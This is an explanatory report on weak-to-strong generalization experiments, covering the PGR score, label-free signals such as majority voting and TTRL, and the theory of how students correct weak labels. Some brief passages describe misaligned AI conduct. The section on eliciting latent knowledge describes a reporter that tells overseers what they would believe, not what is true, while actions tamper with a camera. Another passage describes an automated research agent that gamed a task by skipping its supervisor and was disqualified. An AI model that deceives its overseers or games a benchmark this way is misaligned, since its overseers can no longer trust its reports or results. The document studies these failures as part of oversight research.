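# Label-free signals in weak-to-strong experiments: when they elicit knowledge and when they bypass the supervisor

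## What a weak-to-strong experiment measures and what it can claim

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on labels from a less capable one and measure how much the capable model outperforms its teacher. They use these experiments to study, on a small scale, how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check.

Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the experiment, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user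 asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Some of the reviewer's ratings would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

Studying that situation directly is difficult because scoring the outcome requires the answers that the supervisors lack. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The experimenters have the right answers, so they can score the outcome.

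### The training runs and the score

A weak-to-strong experiment starts with a task that has known answers, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

1. The experimenters split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using ground truth (the correct labels). This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the second half, which it has not seen. Its answers, errors included, are the weak labels.
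3. The experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half with the weak labels as targets. This model is the strong student.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

All the models then take the same test, which the experimenters grade against ground truth.

The first step splits the data because a weak supervisor labeling its own training examples could reproduce the correct answers it had learned, and the student would then in effect be training on ground truth. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept related items, such as two items built on one question, in the same half. The experiment can legitimately use ground truth to train the supervisor, set the ceiling and grade the test, but the method that trains the student should not use it.

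Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Later papers, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) among them, reuse both the pipeline and the score that goes with it, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

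PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 25, so PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so it is less precise when that gap is small. One point of test accuracy moves PGR by 0.04 when the gap is 25 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is 5 points, where ordinary test noise can be mistaken for progress.

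A more serious limitation, for anyone interested in oversight, is that the formula ignores how the student got to 75%. Suppose the same large model, given the same questions but no weak labels, can reach 73% by some other route. This label-free baseline, the best result anyone obtains with the same model and data but without the weak supervisor, corresponds to a PGR of 0.52. The weak labels then account for at most 0.08 of the 0.6, or two percentage points of accuracy. A paper that reported only the 0.6 would be giving a correct number but would mislead most readers about what the supervisor contributed.

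### What the student knows already

Training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher's labels, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. Burns and colleagues proposed that the student, a large model, has already learned the task during pretraining. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to teach the skill and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to apply knowledge or ability it already has.

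Decent evidence supports this premise. For the largest models in the 2023 study, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the language tasks, and five examples are far too few to teach such a task from scratch. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on the same premise, in which weak labels draw out a feature that the strong model learned in pretraining.

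The premise is probably incomplete, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) starts from a case that seems paradoxical if one considers only accuracy, in which a student with 60% accuracy trains on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models are right about different questions. On that account, some of the gain comes from the large model learning things it didn't know from the small model's labels. A label-free method is least likely to reproduce that part of the gain.

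Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave an earlier account of knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out whichever actions are predicted to lead to footage that people like. Some sequences lead to good footage because the diamond is safe, and others because the actions tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must have computed that the tampering would happen, even though the footage doesn't show it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train the system to report such facts.

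An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple scenarios in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two very different reporters would pass this training:

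- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers on the simple scenarios, so they fit the training data equally well. Their answers differ when tampering fools people, which is when the owner of the diamond needs the truth. Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the translator does.

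In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labels contain mistakes by design. The counterpart of the human simulator is a student that learns to predict what its weak supervisor would say. If it did this perfectly in the example above, it would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. Real students fall well short of perfect imitation. For example, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks after plain fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor. But the training objective still rewards imitation, which is the legitimate reason for adding another signal to the weak labels. To stop copying the errors, the student needs information from outside the labels about where they are.

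### Where the rehearsal is easier than the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Both are likely to make the results look too good.

The researchers called one difference between their experiment and supervising a future model "imitation saliency". Salience is how readily a model picks out a concept when nothing specifies which concept is wanted. A future model trained on vast amounts of human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so "what would my supervisor answer?" will be a highly salient concept for it. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes. To see how much this could matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question. It said that the writer thought the answer was correct or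 incorrect, matching the weak supervisor's prediction, and asked for the student's view. Average PGR for plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. For a method that also reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This is an extreme case, since a real model would have to infer its supervisor's errors instead of reading them in the question, but it shows how much of the recovered performance can depend on imitation being hard.

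The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text contained many examples of people answering science questions, arguing about ethics and reviewing products, often competently. These tasks are close to the test tasks, so eliciting good human performance from the student may be easy. Whatever a superhuman model knows beyond human knowledge won't have appeared in its training text as human examples, so it may be harder to elicit.

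As a partial check, the team ran the experiment on images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% test accuracy. The students were linear classifiers on top of DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels, so the pretraining could not have leaked the classification task. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58, and the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The more accurate student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is so much higher, which is a good reason to report the accuracies next to the ratio. These results show that weak-to-strong gains can occur without this kind of leakage. One image task can't settle how much of the gain on language tasks comes from leakage, but my guess is a good deal, given how well a five-example prompt worked there.

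### Signals that need no labels

A label-free signal is any training or selection signal that someone computes without weak labels or ground truth. Most of them belong to one of three kinds:

- **Votes.** Ask the model the same maths question twenty times and keep the most frequent answer.
- **Confidence.** If the model puts 90% on "yes", train it towards a firm "yes", whatever the weak label was.
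- **Consistency.** If the model judges reply A better than reply B, require it to reject the claim that B is better than A.

The voting procedure is called self-consistency, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that it reliably beats taking a single answer. If the model then trains on the winning answer, that answer is a pseudo-label, meaning one the model produced for itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on rewards that need no ground truth, divides the first two kinds in much the same way, calling rewards based on votes "ensemble-based" and those based on confidence "certainty-based". In practice the kinds mix. For example, contrast-consistent search, an early consistency method, searches inside the model for a direction along which a statement and its contradiction receive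 opposite values, and it also favours directions that make those values confident.

Using such signals in a weak-to-strong experiment is legitimate. Burns and colleagues themselves suggested looking for properties of the right answer that are measurable without ground truth, including consistency, a good fit with concepts the model already has, and disagreement with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The field has since widened the goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues score methods by PGR whether or not they work by generalizing from the weak labels.

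"Label-free" methods still get some supervision from pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that when a model improves by making its own answers cohere, the coherence step uses no supervision, but the whole pipeline, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. The model learns which answers go together from its pretraining text, most of which people wrote. Pretraining leakage is therefore a bigger worry for label-free signals than for weak labels. Label-free signals amplify what the model already finds likely, so they should do best on tasks where human text has made the right answer likely.

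### Three claims, and what counts as a bypass

Papers on weak-to-strong training tend to report a PGR without saying what it is evidence for. The same PGR can be used to support at least three different claims. The literature has no settled names for these claims, and the division below is this report's own.

The **supervision claim** is that the weak supervisor's labels caused the gain. It implies that different labels would have produced a different student. This claim must hold for the experiment to stand in for people overseeing a superhuman model through their judgements.

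The **elicitation claim** is weaker: the strong model's ability can be recovered without ground truth, by any means. If the goal is a model that checks mathematics correctly, it doesn't matter whether that ability was recovered using the weak labels or the model's agreement with itself.

The **steering claim** is that the supervisor can decide which concept the strong model applies, even when that concept is not the model's default. Most benchmarks can't test this, because the concept the experimenter wants (the true answer, the correct solution) is also the model's default. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built some tasks where the two differ and found that most of the methods they tried picked up the most salient feature of the data instead of the one specified in the prompt.

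A result is a bypass if it is reported as an effect of supervision but would stay much the same if the supervisor's labels were changed or removed. A result from a method that openly ignores the supervisor is not a bypass unless it is listed in a table of supervision methods. This nearly happened in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where an automated research agent "skipped the teacher entirely" on a maths task, but the company disqualified the entry.

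The verdict on a result depends on the claim it is meant to support, as one published method shows. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem was correct. A Llama model trained on labels from this search reached 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for training on ground truth. On this task, the result supports the elicitation claim about as well as one could ask. Elicitation was also all the researchers wanted from the method, since they describe their aim as "to ignore the weak human supervision altogether".

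Suppose the same result appears in a weak-to-strong comparison with a supervisor that scores 60%. (The supervisor is hypothetical, but the other two scores are real.) PGR is 17.0/18.1, or 0.94, which makes weak supervision look very effective. If the supervisor instead guesses at random and scores 50%, PGR rises to 0.96. PGR rises as the supervisor gets worse because the supervisor's score is subtracted from the other two, which stay the same. The method never consults the supervisor, so the result is a bypass if it is offered as evidence for the supervision claim.

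The result doesn't support the steering claim either. The Internal Coherence Maximization paper tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, using pairs in which exactly one poem did. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, as expected, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Labels from even a careless reader who liked sun poems would have contained some information about the preference.

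## Why training on weak labels already relies on structure the supervisor did not supply

The supervisor in the earlier PGR example answers 60% of the test questions correctly, and its student answers 75% correctly. On at least 15 of every 100 questions, the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. The supervisor's answers to those questions can't explain this, so the improvement must come from something the supervisor did not supply, such as features the student learned in pretraining, a limit on how closely it can fit its labels, or a decision to stop training early. A rule against unsupervised structure would therefore exclude every positive PGR, including those from plain fine-tuning, where the student trains only on weak labels.

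### What plain fine-tuning recovers

Burns and colleagues started from plain fine-tuning in 2023, and their results differed a lot by task.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
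| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" leaves the poor result on reward modelling unexplained, but one of its experiments suggests that the student's representation is part of the reason. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset, without information about which reply people had preferred. Performance gap recovered (PGR) then rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training.

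The gain on language tasks also appears with models from outside OpenAI. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small open model, to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. All the models were near perfect on four of them, and PGR was positive on the other 21.

One way to see how much a student copies is to count how often it gives the same answer as its supervisor on the test. A perfect imitator, with its PGR of 0, would agree every time, and a student that had learned the truth perfectly would agree exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so their students were copying some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising because they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. (A loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers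 reduced the copying further.)

The copying also increased as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy against ground truth peaked gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. This isn't a usable method, because finding the peak requires ground truth, but it means that training length accounts for a fair part of the score. EleutherAI describe the whole effect as a competition between the weak labels, which are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, and the pretrained student's prior, which favours the truth.

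### How neighbours outvote a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) works out one way such a prior could correct mistakes. In its running example, a crude teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

A student trained on these labels with only word counts as input can reproduce the rule exactly. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word, but it then learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. A second student, trained on the same labels, is a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It does better than the rule on some of the reviews the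 rule covers and reasonably well on the reviews it doesn't cover. Since the labels are the same, the difference between the students comes from the representation.

Lang and colleagues call the improvement on labelled examples **pseudo-label correction** and the success on unlabelled ones **coverage expansion**. ("Pseudo-label" here means the teacher's label, not one the student made.) Their explanation uses the neighbours of each example, which for a review could be its paraphrases. It assumes that the student usually gives neighbours the same label and that wrongly labelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A student that repeats the teacher's mistake on one review then also gets many correctly labelled reviews wrong, which raises its training loss more than ignoring the mistake would.

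Suppose there are 100 reviews, all truly positive, in ten groups of ten paraphrases. The weak supervisor wrongly labels 30 of the reviews negative. The student must give every review in a group the same label, and it is trained to disagree with as few weak labels as possible.

- **Three wrong labels in every group.** Calling a group positive means three disagreements and calling it negative means seven, so the student calls every group positive. It makes no errors.
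- **Three groups entirely wrong.** The student can match every weak label, and does. It makes 30 errors, like its supervisor.
- **Six wrong labels in each of five groups.** In those groups the wrong labels outvote the right ones. The student makes 50 errors and ends up worse than its supervisor.

The supervisor is 70% accurate each time. Only the placement of its errors relative to the student's idea of similarity has changed.

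The theorem for labelled examples puts a number on this. For a student that fits the weak labels reasonably well and always treats neighbours alike, it gives

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. The constant c measures expansion: any large enough share p of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than c × p of the wrongly labelled ones. With no expansion, the bound is just disagreement plus α, which always holds and promises no improvement.

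Lang and colleagues estimated c on real film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours. For negative reviews, c was 0.85, and the error rate fell from 0.11 for the rule to 0.04 for the student. For positive reviews, c was 0.50, and the error rate rose from 0.33 to 0.35. A tighter version of the bound gave error rates of 0.05 and 0.37, correctly identifying negative reviews as the class that would improve. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 0.16 and 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These results come from one dataset, and the heuristic search for the worst case could have missed it. The check also needs ground truth to identify which weak labels are wrong.

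### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connected the gain to something anyone can measure without ground truth. They define **misfit** as the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. Their main theorem is

student error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

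so the student improves by at least the amount it fails to fit. The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the weak labels from all the functions the student can express. If the truth is also one of those functions, a version of Pythagoras' theorem puts the student closer to the truth than the weak labels are.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The error is squared error.
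- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when only the last linear layer trains.
- The truth is in that set.
- Training finds the best fit over the whole data distribution, not just a sample.

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, but their result then has extra error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity requirement.

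The film-review example satisfies all four assumptions if the student outputs a number for each group, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The student's best fit for each group is the average of its weak labels.

| Where the 30 wrong labels fall | Weak squared error | Misfit | Student squared error | Student errors with a cut-off at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three in every group | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 of 100 |
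| Three whole groups | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 30 of 100 |
| Six in each of five groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 50 of 100 |

In every row, the student's squared error is exactly the weak supervisor's error minus the misfit. But in the last row, the squared error falls while accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. Most weak-to-strong papers compute PGR from accuracy, so a misfit theorem doesn't guarantee a positive PGR even when its assumptions hold.

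The assumption that the student can express the truth matters even more. Without it, the student's disagreement with the supervisor could just as well reflect a failure to learn something true. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that if a student keeps whatever part of the labels it can represent and drops the rest, its gain exactly equals the supervisor error it drops minus the error it would still make if trained on ground truth. The paper then gives two situations with the same inputs, supervisor outputs and trained students, but different true answers. Training on one supervisor's labels increases the squared error by 1 in the first situation and reduces it by 3 in the second. No amount of unlabelled data would be enough to tell the two apart. Distinguishing them requires some ground truth or an assumption about the task, as does showing that a weak-to-strong method worked.

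### When the gain disappears

The second row of the table shows the simplest failure. The supervisor's errors are smooth in the student's representation, meaning that examples the student represents similarly tend to get similar errors, so the representation gives no basis for rejecting them.

Burns and colleagues produced this failure on purpose with linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. The weak supervisors used only the first few features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors. When the researchers replaced the weak labels with ground truth randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, the student did far better than its labels. They also added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the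 noise was added, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive this split from the two models' representations. The student copies the supervisor errors that its own main features can express. In their toy example, the weak model predicts 60% of the true value plus noise, for a squared error of 0.4. The student's features contain the true value cleanly but nothing that matches the noise. The student fits the weak outputs almost perfectly on its training data, but on new data it predicts about 60% of the true value without the noise, for an error of 0.16. A label-free overlap measure based on this theory tracked student performance in experiments that included 52 language models. This is decent evidence that the idea carries over from linear models to real fine-tuning.

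The figure of 0.16 is 0.4 squared, and a limit of this form seems fairly general. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks in which only the output layer trains. When the target is scaled to size 1 and the teacher is as good as its width allows, the student's error is at best the square of the teacher's. Reaching that limit depends on when training stops, because the student learns the broad pattern first and the teacher's mistakes later. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar sequence in a small image-style network with plenty of data, where the student corrects labels early and overtraining can undo some of the benefit.

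Too many weak labels can have the same effect as too much training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and no early stopping. The student can beat the teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because too few give it no signal and too many pass on the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than its teacher, the result depends on which resource is scarcer, and extra labels help if it is the student's width. They cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain even though the student was much more capable.

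Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on the mix of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks with a misleading cue, such as telling cows from camels when most of the cows are in pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. Animals on unusual backgrounds are the minority group. If that group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels, enough weak labels always produce a gain. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited weak labels. People supervising an advanced model would probably face this mismatch, since they would learn to judge on ordinary cases and then have to label strange ones.

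Most of these results come from linear or nearly linear models, so their exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to GPT-4. They do agree that the same pair of models can produce different PGRs. The PGR also depends on how long training lasted, how many weak labels there were and which mistakes the student could copy.

### What the weak labels still decide

In the film-review example, the student used 100 weak labels to make ten choices, one for each group. A student able to copy anything would make 100 separate choices, while one that had already sorted the reviews into two piles would only have to choose which pile to call positive. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, 100 of its labels settle that single choice correctly about 97% of the time. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time would produce the same student. PGR could be close to 1 in both cases,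 although the supervisor had contributed only one yes-or-no answer. A method that drops the weak labels altogether removes only that answer.

Real students probably take more than that from their labels. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a large model's internal features, using ground truth, and got 72% on average across a set of language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the same kind of classifier, they got 78%, against 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. So the weak labels seem to have reorganised the model's features around the intended task. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to scrambled labels, because some of the improvement might come from any training on those questions. (A zero-shot prompt, which gives the model the question and no examples, would be another useful comparison.)

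The labels also have to pick out the right concept. Suppose a supervisor's judgements of science answers match "this answer is correct" 70% of the time and "this answer sounds confident" 65% of the time. The labels favour correctness only slightly, so a student to which confidence is more salient may learn that instead. Relying more on the student's own tendencies makes this more likely if those tendencies favour the wrong concept. EleutherAI tried a mild form of this, in which a trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expected that many rounds would lead to whichever function is most salient to the student, even if it was unrelated to the task.

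Every successful student uses structure of its own, so using such structure doesn't count against a method. The claim that the weak labels supervise the student depends on how much they still determine, and the claim that they steer it depends on which concept they can select.

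## Majority voting and training on the most common answer

Self-consistency, the simplest of the label-free signals, works well enough on maths problems that researchers also train models on the winning answers.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a question and ask it to reason before it states a final answer.
2. Sample many responses. Sampling is partly random, so the responses differ.
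3. Take the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Group answers that mean the same thing, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count together.
5. Return the answer with the most votes.

Correct solutions to a maths problem all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The right answer can therefore win with well under half the votes. Majority voting is of little use for essays or open-ended advice, where responses rarely match.

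### What more samples can fix

Suppose that each sample gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.35, and that the remaining 0.25 scatters over many other answers. After n samples, the right answer leads its rival by 0.05n votes on average. The random variation in that lead grows only as the square root of n (its standard deviation is about 0.86√n), so the lead eventually dominates. A normal approximation, with ties split evenly, gives the chance that the vote is right:

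| Samples | Right answer 0.40, rival 0.35 | Right answer 0.35, rival 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 64 | 68% | 32% |
| 256 | 82% | 18% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 3% |

In the last column, the model gives the right answer about a third of the time, but a large vote almost never returns it. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, proved a general version of this pattern for independent voters. Under certain conditions, the vote's error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of voters increases, and when those conditions fail, the error rate grows.

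Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The first occurs when the majority answer in the sample differs from the model's most probable answer. For a yes/no question on which the model's chance of being right differs from one half by γ, the probability of this error is at most exp(−2mγ²) with m samples, so more sampling drives it toward zero. The second occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More sampling can't fix this, and in general nobody can detect it without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

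A test set usually contains questions of both kinds, so its overall score can rise or fall as votes are added. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes/no questions and 45% of the time on the other half, a single answer is right 67.5% of the time on average. Five votes raise this to about 70%, but 101 votes lower it to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) classifies the curves that such mixtures can produce, and cites a real case in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell with more votes.

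### Who casts the votes

"Majority vote" can refer to three procedures that have little in common beyond the counting.

Majority voting over samples from the strong student is called self-consistency. The votes reflect what the student knows and how it interprets the question, so they don't change when the weak supervisor is replaced with a better or worse one.

**Candidate answers in the dataset.** Some benchmarks turn maths problems into yes/no items, each of which pairs a problem with one proposed solution. Suppose a dataset has eight proposed solutions per problem, four right and four wrong. The four right ones share a final answer, and the wrong ones usually don't. A rule that accepts a solution whenever its final answer is the most common one for that problem will then score close to 100%, even though no model has read the solutions. The rule works because of how someone built the dataset.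 It would be useless with one right solution per problem, and a person checking a single solution to a new problem would have nothing to count. (The automated agent that skipped the teacher in Anthropic's study also relied on each problem's most frequent answer.)

**Several weak supervisors.** If eleven supervisors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 75% of the time. Real supervisors share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. Eleven copies of one supervisor would still score 60%. The votes are weak labels, so training on the majority answer is ordinary supervision by a panel, and PGR should use the panel's accuracy as the weak baseline. If the ceiling is 85%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.6 against one of these supervisors and about 0 against the panel.

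| Source of votes | Supervision claim | Elicitation claim | Steering claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples from the strong student | No support | Supported where the student's favourite answer is usually right | No support: the vote returns the student's default |
| Candidate answers in the dataset | No support | No support: the score comes from the dataset's construction | No support |
| Several weak supervisors | Supported if the student beats the panel and depends on its labels | Supported on the same condition | Testable: the panel can vote for a concept that is not the default |

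If researchers fine-tune the student on weak labels before taking a majority vote over its answers, the result may partly reflect the supervisor's influence. It is hard to tell how much unless they also report the majority-vote result for the same model without that fine-tuning.

### Training on the vote

Self-consistency leaves the model unchanged and pays for many samples on every question. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained the model on the result of the vote instead. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the training uses the questions of the test itself, without their answers. The loop is short:

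1. Sample 64 responses to a question. Their most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. Keep 32 of the responses. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that question and less likely if it is below.
4. Repeat over the whole test, between 10 and 80 times depending on its size. The updated model casts the next round of votes.

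The gains were large on three sets of competition maths problems and small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single response, in percent, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
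| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The weak GPQA results fit the explanation of why voting works. With four options to choose from, wrong answers have little room to scatter.

Two comparisons in the paper support the elicitation claim. On MATH-500, the 7B maths model improved almost as much as a copy trained on the same test questions with their true answers. After training, its single answers were also more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over 64 samples, so it did more than memorise its first set of votes.

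Some of the improvement probably comes from changes in how the model answers rather than from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, but 36.3% of the medium ones. A lack of mathematical ability would not explain why it did worse on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged about 2,300 tokens (word fragments), against a limit of 3,072. After training on them, its responses averaged about 620. Most likely, the untrained model often rambled or failed to finish, and training taught it to give its answer and stop. That would also help explain why even random rewards improve some models.

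Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner estimate in *DE-Venus* because they trained on one set of problems and tested on others. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, TTRL averaged 42.7% on six maths tests, compared with 46.7% for training with true labels. On three general reasoning tests, TTRL averaged 67.0% and training with true labels averaged 69.0%. For this model and data, a weak-to-strong method would have to beat the label-free baseline of 42.7% on the maths tests.

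The averages also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL training on three models. Of these problems, 44.5% were solvable before training and stayed so, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved ("learned"), and 21.6% got worse ("degraded"). Comparing the last two figures is a little unfair to TTRL, because "learned" means gaining an ability from nothing, while "degraded" means a drop in accuracy. Still, the losses were large in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, 53.8% of its problems degraded and 0.2% were learned, even though its overall accuracy rose. Among the problems that ended badly, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training. Only 0.8% of problems degraded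 for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Before training, the 7B maths model's most common answer was right for only 37% of AIME 2024 problems, yet training on those answers roughly tripled the model's accuracy. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose that, of 64 responses, 10 give the most common wrong answer, 4 give the right answer and 50 give other wrong answers. The vote is wrong, but the 50 other wrong responses correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call correct rewards from a wrong vote "lucky hits".

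This explanation seems incomplete. In the example, every response that receives a reward of 1 is wrong, and the four correct responses are penalised. Training on this question alone would push the model towards a wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the sum to shared parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong pseudo-labels. If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows only as the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size.

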